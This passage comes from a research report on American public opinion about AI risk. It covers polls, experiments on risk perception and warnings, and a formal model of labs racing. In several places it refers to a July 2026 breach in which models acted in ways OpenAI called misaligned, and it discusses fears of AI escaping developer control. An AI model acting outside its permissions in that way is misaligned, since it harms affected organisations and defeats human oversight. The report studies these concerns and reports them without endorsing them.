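| Gallup | 4–11 May, 3,270 adults | AI does more harm than good | 39% | 31% (2025), 40% (2023) |
| Gallup | the same | AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | 79% | 73% (2025) |
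| Reuters | 3–8 June, 4,531 adults | I am worried about the increased use of AI | 73% | 68% (2023) |

Opinion of AI clearly worsened between 2025 and 2026. The longer trend is less clear, because Gallup's figure for harm only returned to its 2023 level. The table also shows how much results depend on the answers offered. Quinnipiac and Gallup asked nearly the same question about harm and good, but their results are 16 points apart. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% did.

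Lack of experience with AI is not making the public complacent, although the usual explanation for complacency is that few people use the best systems. People who don't use AI are the most pessimistic about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. Among those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its effect on the country over ten years to be negative and 9% expected it to be positive. Heavy users were evenly divided, with 29% expecting a negative effect and 29% a positive one. People who dislike AI probably avoid it, so this difference may not mean that using AI reassures people.

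Knowledge is harder to measure because people overrate their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* suggests that such self-ratings are a poor guide to what people know. The researchers surveyed 5,154 online volunteers between 5 July and 1 August 2026, and 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. They averaged 48% correct, about what guessing would give if everyone had to pick one of two answers. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but they averaged only 49% correct.

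Public worry about AI is therefore based on little technical understanding. That is a reason to doubt its accuracy, but ignorance could make people worry too much as easily as too little.

### Surprise at the pace

Part (a) of the claim, about how fast capability grows, has some support. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 51% of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said slower. If people's errors were evenly balanced, the "faster" and "slower" groups would be about the same size. However, the answers rely on memory, since nobody recorded what these people had expected beforehand.

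When members of the public make numerical forecasts, as in the LEAP survey, their numbers are only a little lower than the experts'. Experts therefore share most of the public's error about the speed of AI progress.

Opinions about what AI can do now are also changing slowly. In 2026, Gallup found that Americans still rated AI below people at every task it had also asked about in 2023, including driving and medical advice. The share who think AI drives worse than a person fell by seven percentage points over those three years.

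### Before and after the breach

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. If warning shots change public opinion, polls taken before and after that date should differ. Several pollsters have asked whether AI is moving too fast, so that is the obvious question to compare, although it measures the pace people want rather than the pace they expected.

*Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) gives a Fox News figure from January. YouGov, which draws its samples from a panel of volunteers, published results in *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) and, three weeks later, *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) affect economy negatively than positively* (2026). After the disclosure, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed a random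 sample of 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Associated Press, 2026) describe the results.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, reported by Draeger | January | Registered voters | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | Adults | 71% | 27% | 2% |
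| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | Adults | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, reported by the Associated Press | 24–28 September | Adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

We cannot safely conclude from these polls that the breach either alarmed or calmed people. Comparing September with January suggests that it alarmed them, but comparing September with early May suggests that it calmed them. Fox News asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, whereas AP-NORC asked all adults about its development. AP-NORC's figure also has a margin of error of 2.9 points either way, so it could easily be 62% or 66%.

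The two YouGov results show the problem best, because they come from one company three weeks apart. The answers in the first poll add up to 100% and those in the second to only 88%, which suggests that only the second poll let people say they were unsure. Among those who picked one of the three answers, the share saying "too fast" was 71% in the first poll and 74% in the second, so the apparent fall of six points may have been a small rise. Only an experiment that randomly assigns respondents to different wordings can measure exactly how much the wording contributes.

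Comparing answers to the same question from the same pollster is safer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, repeated the question about daily life. The share expecting more harm than good was 53%, against 55% in March, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. Chance alone could produce a difference of nearly five points between samples the size of March's, so the breach may have had a small effect that these polls could not detect. A large effect is unlikely, at least on this question. The bigger change in the share expecting more harm, from 44% to 55%, happened before the breach. People's opinions can evidently worsen without a single dramatic incident, though these polls don't show what would change the behaviour of companies and governments.

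The same release also reports that 73% of Americans are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This does not show a fall from the 80% who were concerned in March, because the March question was about AI in general.

Other September polls are harder to interpret. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. It measured worry after the breach, so it doesn't show whether worry had changed. YouGov published its own survey of 18–21 September under the title *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Concerns could be rising even though Quinnipiac found little change, since people may come to see AI's risks as more serious without expecting more harm in their own daily lives.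 But the leaders of several labs had called for a slowdown by then, so the breach would not be the only possible cause of a rise.

Steady totals may also hide changes within each party. In YouGov's survey of late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. The same caution about comparing different pollsters applies here, but Rutgers found a similar split when it repeated its own question. Between late 2024 and August 2026, overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely moved, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

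Annenberg has the best baseline for measuring the effect of the breach. Its survey ended on 19 July, two days before the disclosure, and 1,241 of the participants had also answered in February and March. Between then and July, the share expecting AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. If Annenberg surveys the same people again, it can see whether individuals changed their minds.

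### Worry and salience

People can say they are worried about a problem when asked, yet seldom think about it. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much a problem occupies people's attention. A pollster who asks only about AI prompts respondents to think about it, so asking them to choose among all the country's problems is a better test of whether AI matters to them the rest of the time.

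Two polls of registered voters in the spring of 2026 asked about AI in different ways and gave very different pictures of how much it matters to them. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, Fox News, 2026) reports that 77% of 1,002 voters considered federal regulation of AI extremely or very urgent. About two weeks later, the magazine *The Argument* surveyed 3,008 voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of them thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% placed AI among their top two issues.

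Those two groups hardly overlapped. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves only about 2% who expected extinction and included AI. So around 7% of the voters who expected extinction gave AI priority, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. The gap could be somewhat larger because the figures are rounded, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to have had almost no effect on how people ranked it.

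Some respondents who called extinction "likely" may not have meant it, since saying so to an interviewer has no consequences for them and people may use the word to express general dislike. Others may have meant it but thought extinction was far away. The poll came seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so it cannot show whether the breach made AI more salient.

### Which harms come first

When people choose from a list, they put familiar harms at the top. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April poll of 1,001 registered voters for Fox News, in which 63% said AI hurts people's privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. Only 30% said it hurts their own lives. Annenberg found the same order when it asked about the next ten years, with 69% expecting harm to privacy, 61% to children's safety online and 58% to jobs. Medical research was the main exception,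 with 57% expecting AI to help and 16% expecting it to hurt.

Electricity can outrank even jobs as a public concern. Draeger cites a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss. The list may have favoured electricity, since the poll also asked about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Cost still had a large effect on support for a new data centre nearby, which fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 to the monthly electricity bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

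Opinion has also moved fastest on data centres. Annenberg found that opposition to building one locally rose from 49% to 61% between its two surveys, while people's overall view of AI stayed about the same. A nearby building and a higher bill are easier to picture than a model that escapes its developers, and residents can do something about them at a council meeting.

No poll has put loss of control, jobs and electricity prices in one list, so it is unclear how the public ranks them. When pollsters raise the subject, though, people rate control about as highly as jobs. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about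 autonomous AI agents doing so, a large share for a danger that was recently confined to science fiction.

There is little sign that these opinions decide votes. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. When a Fox News poll in April made voters choose one party, they split 51% to 46%. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have no reason to choose between them on that issue. However, the Associated Press reported that data centres became prominent in some major races before the November 2026 midterm elections, so AI may affect elections through concern about electricity bills sooner than through fear of losing control of AI.

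Jain expects that to change if people experience the harm. He compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little indication of how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022. The comparison supports part (d) of the claim, that only an incident will move people. But abortion was already one of the most familiar issues in American politics, and the two parties had taken opposite sides on it, neither of which is true of AI yet.

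### What specialists in AI risk expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the most detailed recent benchmark for judging the public's worry. It surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

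The specialists estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause over the following five years, dividing 100 points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. They first assumed "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no further precautions. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21%), concentration of power (18%) and competition between developers or states (16.6%). When they assumed that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

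In this study, "catastrophic" covers much more than extinction. On the full scale published by MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, the catastrophic level includes more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, a worldwide loss of privacy, a "global breakdown of truth and trust" and irreversible authoritarian rule. Any one of these was enough for a catastrophic rating, because the researchers told participants to choose the most severe level that any type of harm would reach.

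The financial threshold is the easiest to cross. If cybercrime losses reported to the FBI stayed at their 2025 level, they would exceed $100 billion over five years. AI causes only part of those losses, and participants may have pictured one large event instead of a running total. Even so, an expert could give a high probability of "catastrophe" while expecting something much less severe than the word suggests.

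The choice of participants also affected the result. Participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* needed either two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or policy, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited people from a database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, advertised through professional networks and let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part. People who spend their careers on AI's harms are likely to worry more than AI researchers in general, and those who volunteer for such a survey may worry more still. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this. But the open letter from lab employees shows that concern extends beyond such specialists.

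Each participant rated only the risks they knew about, so some averages come from as few as 34 people. An average can also hide deep disagreement. If nine experts say 5% and one says 65%, their average is 11%. Saeri and colleagues found that participants differed most on how much probability to give to the worst outcomes.

The 18 figures also cannot be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap. If AI helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, that one event could fall under several of them. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely, but these risks are not independent, and the participants never estimated that overall chance. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". For an estimate of 10%, that range includes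 both 2% and 20%.

### Which version of the claim survives

By these benchmarks, many members of the public do not underestimate the danger. A voter who calls extinction "likely" presumably means a chance above 50%, whereas the experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. Voters who think extinction unlikely are harder to compare with the experts, because they could mean a chance of 0.1% or 40%. Pollsters usually ask how concerned people are, not how probable they think a disaster is, so their results cannot show that the public underestimates the harm.

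The public's sense of which dangers matter is not obviously wrong either. Most people fear human misuse of AI more than autonomous agents, and the specialists in the MIT study most often named weapons and cyberattacks among their three greatest concerns. The specialists also shared the public's worry about jobs, since inequality and unemployment was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with precautions.

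The polls therefore best support the claim that people expect harm from AI but give it little priority. This is the accusation that part (c) originally made against the labs, applied here to voters. The polls moderately support the narrower claim that people underestimated how fast AI would advance, and they contradict the popular claim that Americans are unaware AI could be dangerous.

People who rank AI as a low priority may still worry about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his chief worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned the killer robots of the film *Terminator*. He said of where AI was heading, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A candidate or a law that offered some control over AI would help someone in his position more than further evidence of danger.

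## Experiments on how people judge and respond to danger

Polls show that Americans worry about AI but give it little priority. Experiments are better suited to finding out why. When researchers randomly assign people to face a danger alone or in company, or to read a warning or not, a large difference between the groups is probably due to that one change. Most of the classic experiments concern smoke, storms, epidemics or small gambles, so their results apply to AI only if it presents people with the same kind of problem. A few recent experiments tested warnings about AI directly.

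### Growth that doubles

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to expect something that multiplies at a steady rate to grow much more slowly than it will. Suppose a measure of AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every four months. It will reach 8 after one year and 64 after two. Someone who extends the first four months' growth in a straight line will predict 4 after one year, half the true figure, and 7 after two, about a ninth of it.

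In a classic experiment published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue a rapidly growing series. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave answers that were less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave answers that were less than a tenth of it.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) summarises the error in a formula. If each value in a series is e^b times the one before, people continue the series as though the multiplier were α × e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. Someone without the bias would have a β of 1. For a series that doubles at each step, an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 give a multiplier of about 1.15, so the person expects growth of 15% per step instead of 100%. They would expect the AI capability in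 the example to be only 1.5 times larger after a year and 2.3 times larger after two, which is further from the truth than the straight line. Showing people more of the series did not improve their estimates.

*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) presents the 1975 experiment as flawed research that scientists increasingly cited during the COVID-19 pandemic. But the evidence for the bias no longer depends on that experiment. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment in which 122 people predicted the course of an epidemic from graphs while the real pandemic was in the news every day. They still greatly underestimated the growth, especially when the epidemic was further advanced. They did much better with logarithmic graphs, on which steady doubling appears as a straight line.

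Researchers also used the pandemic to test whether correcting the bias changes what people want done. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020, when infections in the United States were doubling about every three days. Participants first guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth, by 45.7% on average.

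The researchers then gave half of a new sample a short note telling them that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that American cases kept doubling every three days. Those who read it made better estimates and supported social distancing more than the rest. However, the rest were not told how fast cases were doubling, and that alarming fact alone could have raised support.

A further test avoided that problem. Everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later, but half of them had to work it out in five three-day steps. That group's final estimates were 173% higher, and they were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown. The statistical evidence for both effects on support was modest. If the instructions had made no difference, chance would produce gaps that large in about one study in 50 and one in 40, respectively.

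People support precautions more readily than they take them. Tranter and Vittert (2020), in *Understanding exponential growth amid pandemic*, surveyed people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States and found that those who understood exponential growth better were no more likely to practise social distancing. Lammers and colleagues measured opinions about what everybody should do, so their findings are compatible with this result.

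People also underestimate the benefit of slowing exponential growth. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, subjects estimated how far an epidemic would spread at a fast rate and at a slow rate, and how many cases the slower rate would prevent. The last answer should equal the difference between the first two, but in two versions of the task, 66% and 76% of subjects gave a smaller number. The same arithmetic applies to a slowdown in AI. If the capability in the example doubled every six months, it would grow 16-fold in two years instead of 64-fold.

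It is less clear that this bias explains past errors about AI. The participants who estimated infections in steps knew the doubling time, whereas forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and how long any trend will last. Many of the results that surprised forecasters were percentage scores, which cannot keep doubling. The bias also does not show clearly in the LEAP survey of April 2026, in which members of the public expected METR's record for the length of software tasks to double by the end of the year. Under Wagenaar and Timmers' formula, with β at 0.2, a person would expect a doubling only if the true trend were a 32-fold rise. The public either extrapolated far better than people do in the laboratory or reached its answer in some other way.

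### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument relies on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came through an air vent, until they had trouble seeing. According to Themantic Education's *Key Studies*, people on their own reported the smoke 75% of the time, groups of three did so 38% of the time, and participants sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke did so 10% of the time.

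The result for groups is more striking than it looks, because any of the three members could have reported the smoke. If each had acted as people did when alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups. Latané and Darley argue that people who are unsure what is happening look to one another for guidance. Each sees the others sitting calmly and concludes that there is probably no danger, without realising that the others are doing the same. People may also keep quiet for fear of looking foolish.

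The presence of other people can discourage someone from acting in an emergency, even when they can't see each other. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed they alone could hear it, and others believed one or four unseen people could hear it too. Those who thought others were listening felt less responsible and were slower to get help. Measures of personality and background did not predict who would help, which suggests the situation mattered more than individual differences between participants.

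There is good evidence that these findings don't apply to every emergency. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. In each place, there was about a 90% chance that at least one bystander would intervene, and the chance was highest when the most people were present. Part of the difference is that larger groups contain more people who might step in. If each of ten bystanders has a 25% chance of intervening, at least one will do so 94% of the time. But that cannot be the whole explanation, since in the smoke experiment whole groups did worse than single people. A more likely reason is that a fight is easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent could be a heating fault.

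Before July 2026, AI was more like the smoke, because people could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. The comparison was imperfect even then. The students had a few minutes and no information, while people who work on AI have had years to discuss the danger with one another. Latané and Darley's actors also showed no concern, whereas the heads of AI companies say publicly that their technology could be disastrous and keep building it. Neither experiment shows whether onlookers would follow what the company heads say or what they do.

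A lab that carries on because its rivals would carry on anyway is assuming that nobody else will stop, whereas a bystander who hears a seizure can hope that somebody else is already helping. Making each lab feel more responsible might solve the bystander's problem, but each lab would still expect its rivals to carry on.

The experiments suggest that it would help to let people find out what others privately think. The open letter from lab employees may have done this, because staff who had kept their doubts to themselves could see that more than a thousand colleagues shared them.

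### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations seldom learn from near misses, even though a near miss exposes a hazard without causing a disaster. Managers judge the near miss to be a success, so they feel safer afterwards.

To separate the risk people feel from the risk they could calculate, Dillon and Tinsley gave all the participants in one experiment the same data about past failures, but gave only some of them an extra paragraph about near misses. Suppose engineers know that a procedure has a 10% chance of ending in disaster each time. Three safe results in a row will happen 73% of the time, so a run of three is no reason to think the procedure has become safer. People who don't know the risk can learn a little from the three safe results, but they would learn more by asking how close each one came to failure.

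Dillon described the usual reaction to a near-miss as "It worked, so let's do it again", quoted in Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012). Tinsley added that people protect their pride by crediting a good result to their own control rather than to chance. As lucky escapes accumulate, they can lead to normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept repeated departures from its own safety rules.

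Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. If a hurricane turns away in the last hour, a householder can conclude that hurricanes tend to miss the town, or that a slight change in the wind would have taken the roof off. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened rate the danger higher and take more precautions.

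Without prompting, people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health and safety specialists, calls the research on this unequivocal. Few people other than safety professionals treat near misses as warnings before anything bad has happened.

This finding is relevant to the Hugging Face breach because people could describe the same facts either way, by stressing how limited the damage was or by asking what the models would have done inside a hospital's network. The lab that ran the models usually has the fullest information and a commercial reason to sound reassuring. But OpenAI called the models' actions misaligned, and Altman called the breach a wake-up call. Both descriptions are closer to the alarming version. If the experimental findings apply here, this wording should have made people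 more cautious than silence would have.

However, participants in these experiments decide what to do about a hazard within minutes, and their careers are not at risk. A manager who wants to treat a near miss as a failure may have to delay a product and admit that a colleague made a mistake. The experiments show that managers can misread a near miss even without such pressures, but they cannot measure how often pressure is the real reason for doing nothing.

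### Dangers people read about and dangers they meet

Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people know of the possibility only from descriptions. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested whether people choose differently when they learn about risks from descriptions rather than experience. They gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two options, with real money at stake. Half the students read each option's possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw a button for each option, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random from that option. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for money.

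One of the choices was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% risk of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (a loss of 3.2 points). Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned them by pressing buttons. Rare gains also influenced the button-pressers less. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of the readers took the gamble, compared with 20% of the button-pressers. Over all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

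The main reason is that people stopped looking too soon. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times in all, or about seven times per button, and someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that has a 10% probability. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its probability predicted took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as predicted. Recent outcomes also counted for more than earlier ones. The second half of the outcomes a student saw predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

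Critics have replied that small samples could explain the whole difference. If so, the students chose sensibly on the evidence they had, and more presses would have solved the problem. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even after allowing for small samples. On either explanation, people who have used something many times without trouble will tend to neglect a rare danger in it.

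In an example Hau (2008) cites from outside the laboratory, Israelis living in an area that had suffered repeated terrorist attacks were more willing to take risks than foreign tourists who had only heard about the attacks. The residents had also lived through thousands of days on which nothing happened to them.

Each ordinary conversation with a chatbot is like pressing the button without suffering a large loss. This may partly explain why heavy users of AI in the Annenberg survey were less pessimistic than non-users. It may also explain why the July breach affected Altman more than years of reading about such events had.

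The students who read the odds, however, behaved as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was. Someone who knows about AI disasters only from articles may therefore give them too much weight, so the experiment is better evidence of complacency among people who work with AI every day than among the public. It also gives a reason to doubt that one incident will change behaviour for long. If recent experience counts most, the incident's effect should fade as uneventful months follow it. That is an inference from small gambles with fixed odds, and AI's dangers have no known fixed odds.

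### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

The largest experiments on AI warnings tested the long-standing objection that speculating about AI escaping human control and destroying humanity draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the three online studies, which ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

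Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they gave all three ratings.

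In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one study they slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms. In another they lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, but a larger study did not reproduce that drop. The drop also narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for having registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for chance alone to produce three or four apparent effects. In every group, participants thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones.

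These results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make a person care less about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point about the study and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can cause documented harms to be overlooked.

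### How far warnings move opinion

Longer warnings can shift some opinions in a single sitting. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans extracts from three published articles on catastrophic risks from AI. One extract compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

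Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a change than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These figures mean that a change almost certainly occurred, but they don't measure its size. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the main subject of such warnings. Readers' expectations about AI replacing human workers hardly changed.

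The finding on society is more trustworthy than the one on testing. Participants answered the same question about society before and after reading, but the questions about testing changed, which could explain some of the drop in confidence. Hou and colleagues also did not directly compare participants with people who had read something else. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly.

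In the main part of the same study, which was properly randomised, another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Half read versions that made the systems sound human, with phrases about how models "think" and "make decisions". This wording had almost no effect on their opinions, which suggests that the content of a warning matters more than vivid phrasing, at least after one reading.

A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 seemed to have a stronger effect. The event was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and included a conversation between opposing sides. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought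 that reducing this risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93% to 96%.

These people had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The differences among them are more informative than the average. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The newcomers may have learned something important that the experts already knew, or they may simply have been easier to persuade. Either way, the people who run AI labs are much more like the experts, so another presentation of the case is unlikely to persuade them.

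Changing a belief about AI does not necessarily change what people want governments to do. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. They told three groups that AI able to transform the economy would arrive in 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, and told a control group nothing. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the earlier dates generally caused no more concern about job loss than the later ones. Taken together, the three messages made people more worried about unemployment but did not change their support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

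In the pandemic studies, by contrast, correcting people's beliefs did raise their support for precautions. One reason may be that infections were doubling while participants answered, and the proposed remedy was obvious. Another possible reason is that many of Menon and Zhang's participants didn't believe the message. ScienceBlog reports that most did not change their minds about when automation would affect them. If so, the experiment shows how hard it is to convince people that AI is near, but not what they would want if convinced.

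### Warnings sent to legislators

Opinions recorded at the end of a survey may fade within days, and even a lasting change in one person's opinion may not change what their organisation does. An executive who becomes more worried about AI still faces the same rivals, investors and deadlines. The best experiments on what changes institutions would therefore test people who hold power and record what they do.

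Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, came closer to this than the opinion studies. Working with a think tank on AI, they emailed the offices of nearly every state legislator in the United States, more than 7,300 in total. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and the control emails only introduced the think tank. Half the emails of each type were about technological competition and half about ethics, which made six versions. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

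The researchers then recorded whether each office clicked on a link to learn more, or registered for and attended an online seminar. Expert information raised this engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. The difference was too small to show that stories work better, but they did at least as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. The ethical and economic versions did equally well.

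These percentages are relative to the control group. For example, if 3 in 100 offices would have responded to the plain introduction, a 34% increase would bring that to about 4 in 100. Clicking a link takes a legislator almost no effort, whereas passing a law takes time, allies and often a fight with the industry. The emails were sent in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and offered general information about AI, not a warning of imminent catastrophe. The results show that an account of a real incident can get a little more attention from officials. The researchers did not test whether that attention would have led to a bill.

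*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislators in states with no AI laws were more likely to respond, perhaps because the subject was new to them. Legislatures with more staff and resources also responded much more. Some American legislatures meet for only a month a year, and Schiff and Schiff point out that those with the least access to information arguably need it most.

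## Models of why competing labs do not slow down

An executive who believes a warning still has to decide what to do about rivals. Researchers have studied that decision with formal models in which every competitor knows the odds of disaster and picks the option that is best for itself. These models show when labs that understand the danger would still continue, as part (c) of the claim supposes.

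### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

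Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for hostility. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk. Teams therefore cut safety until se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), capped at 1 (total safety). This is a Nash equilibrium, because no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

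With two fully hostile teams and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Although neither team has misjudged anything, each has a 25% chance of a successful AI, compared with 50% if both had chosen total safety.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
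|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility between teams increases the danger in every case. Adding teams usually does too, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking (a high μ) and each team knows only its own capability. In that case more teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

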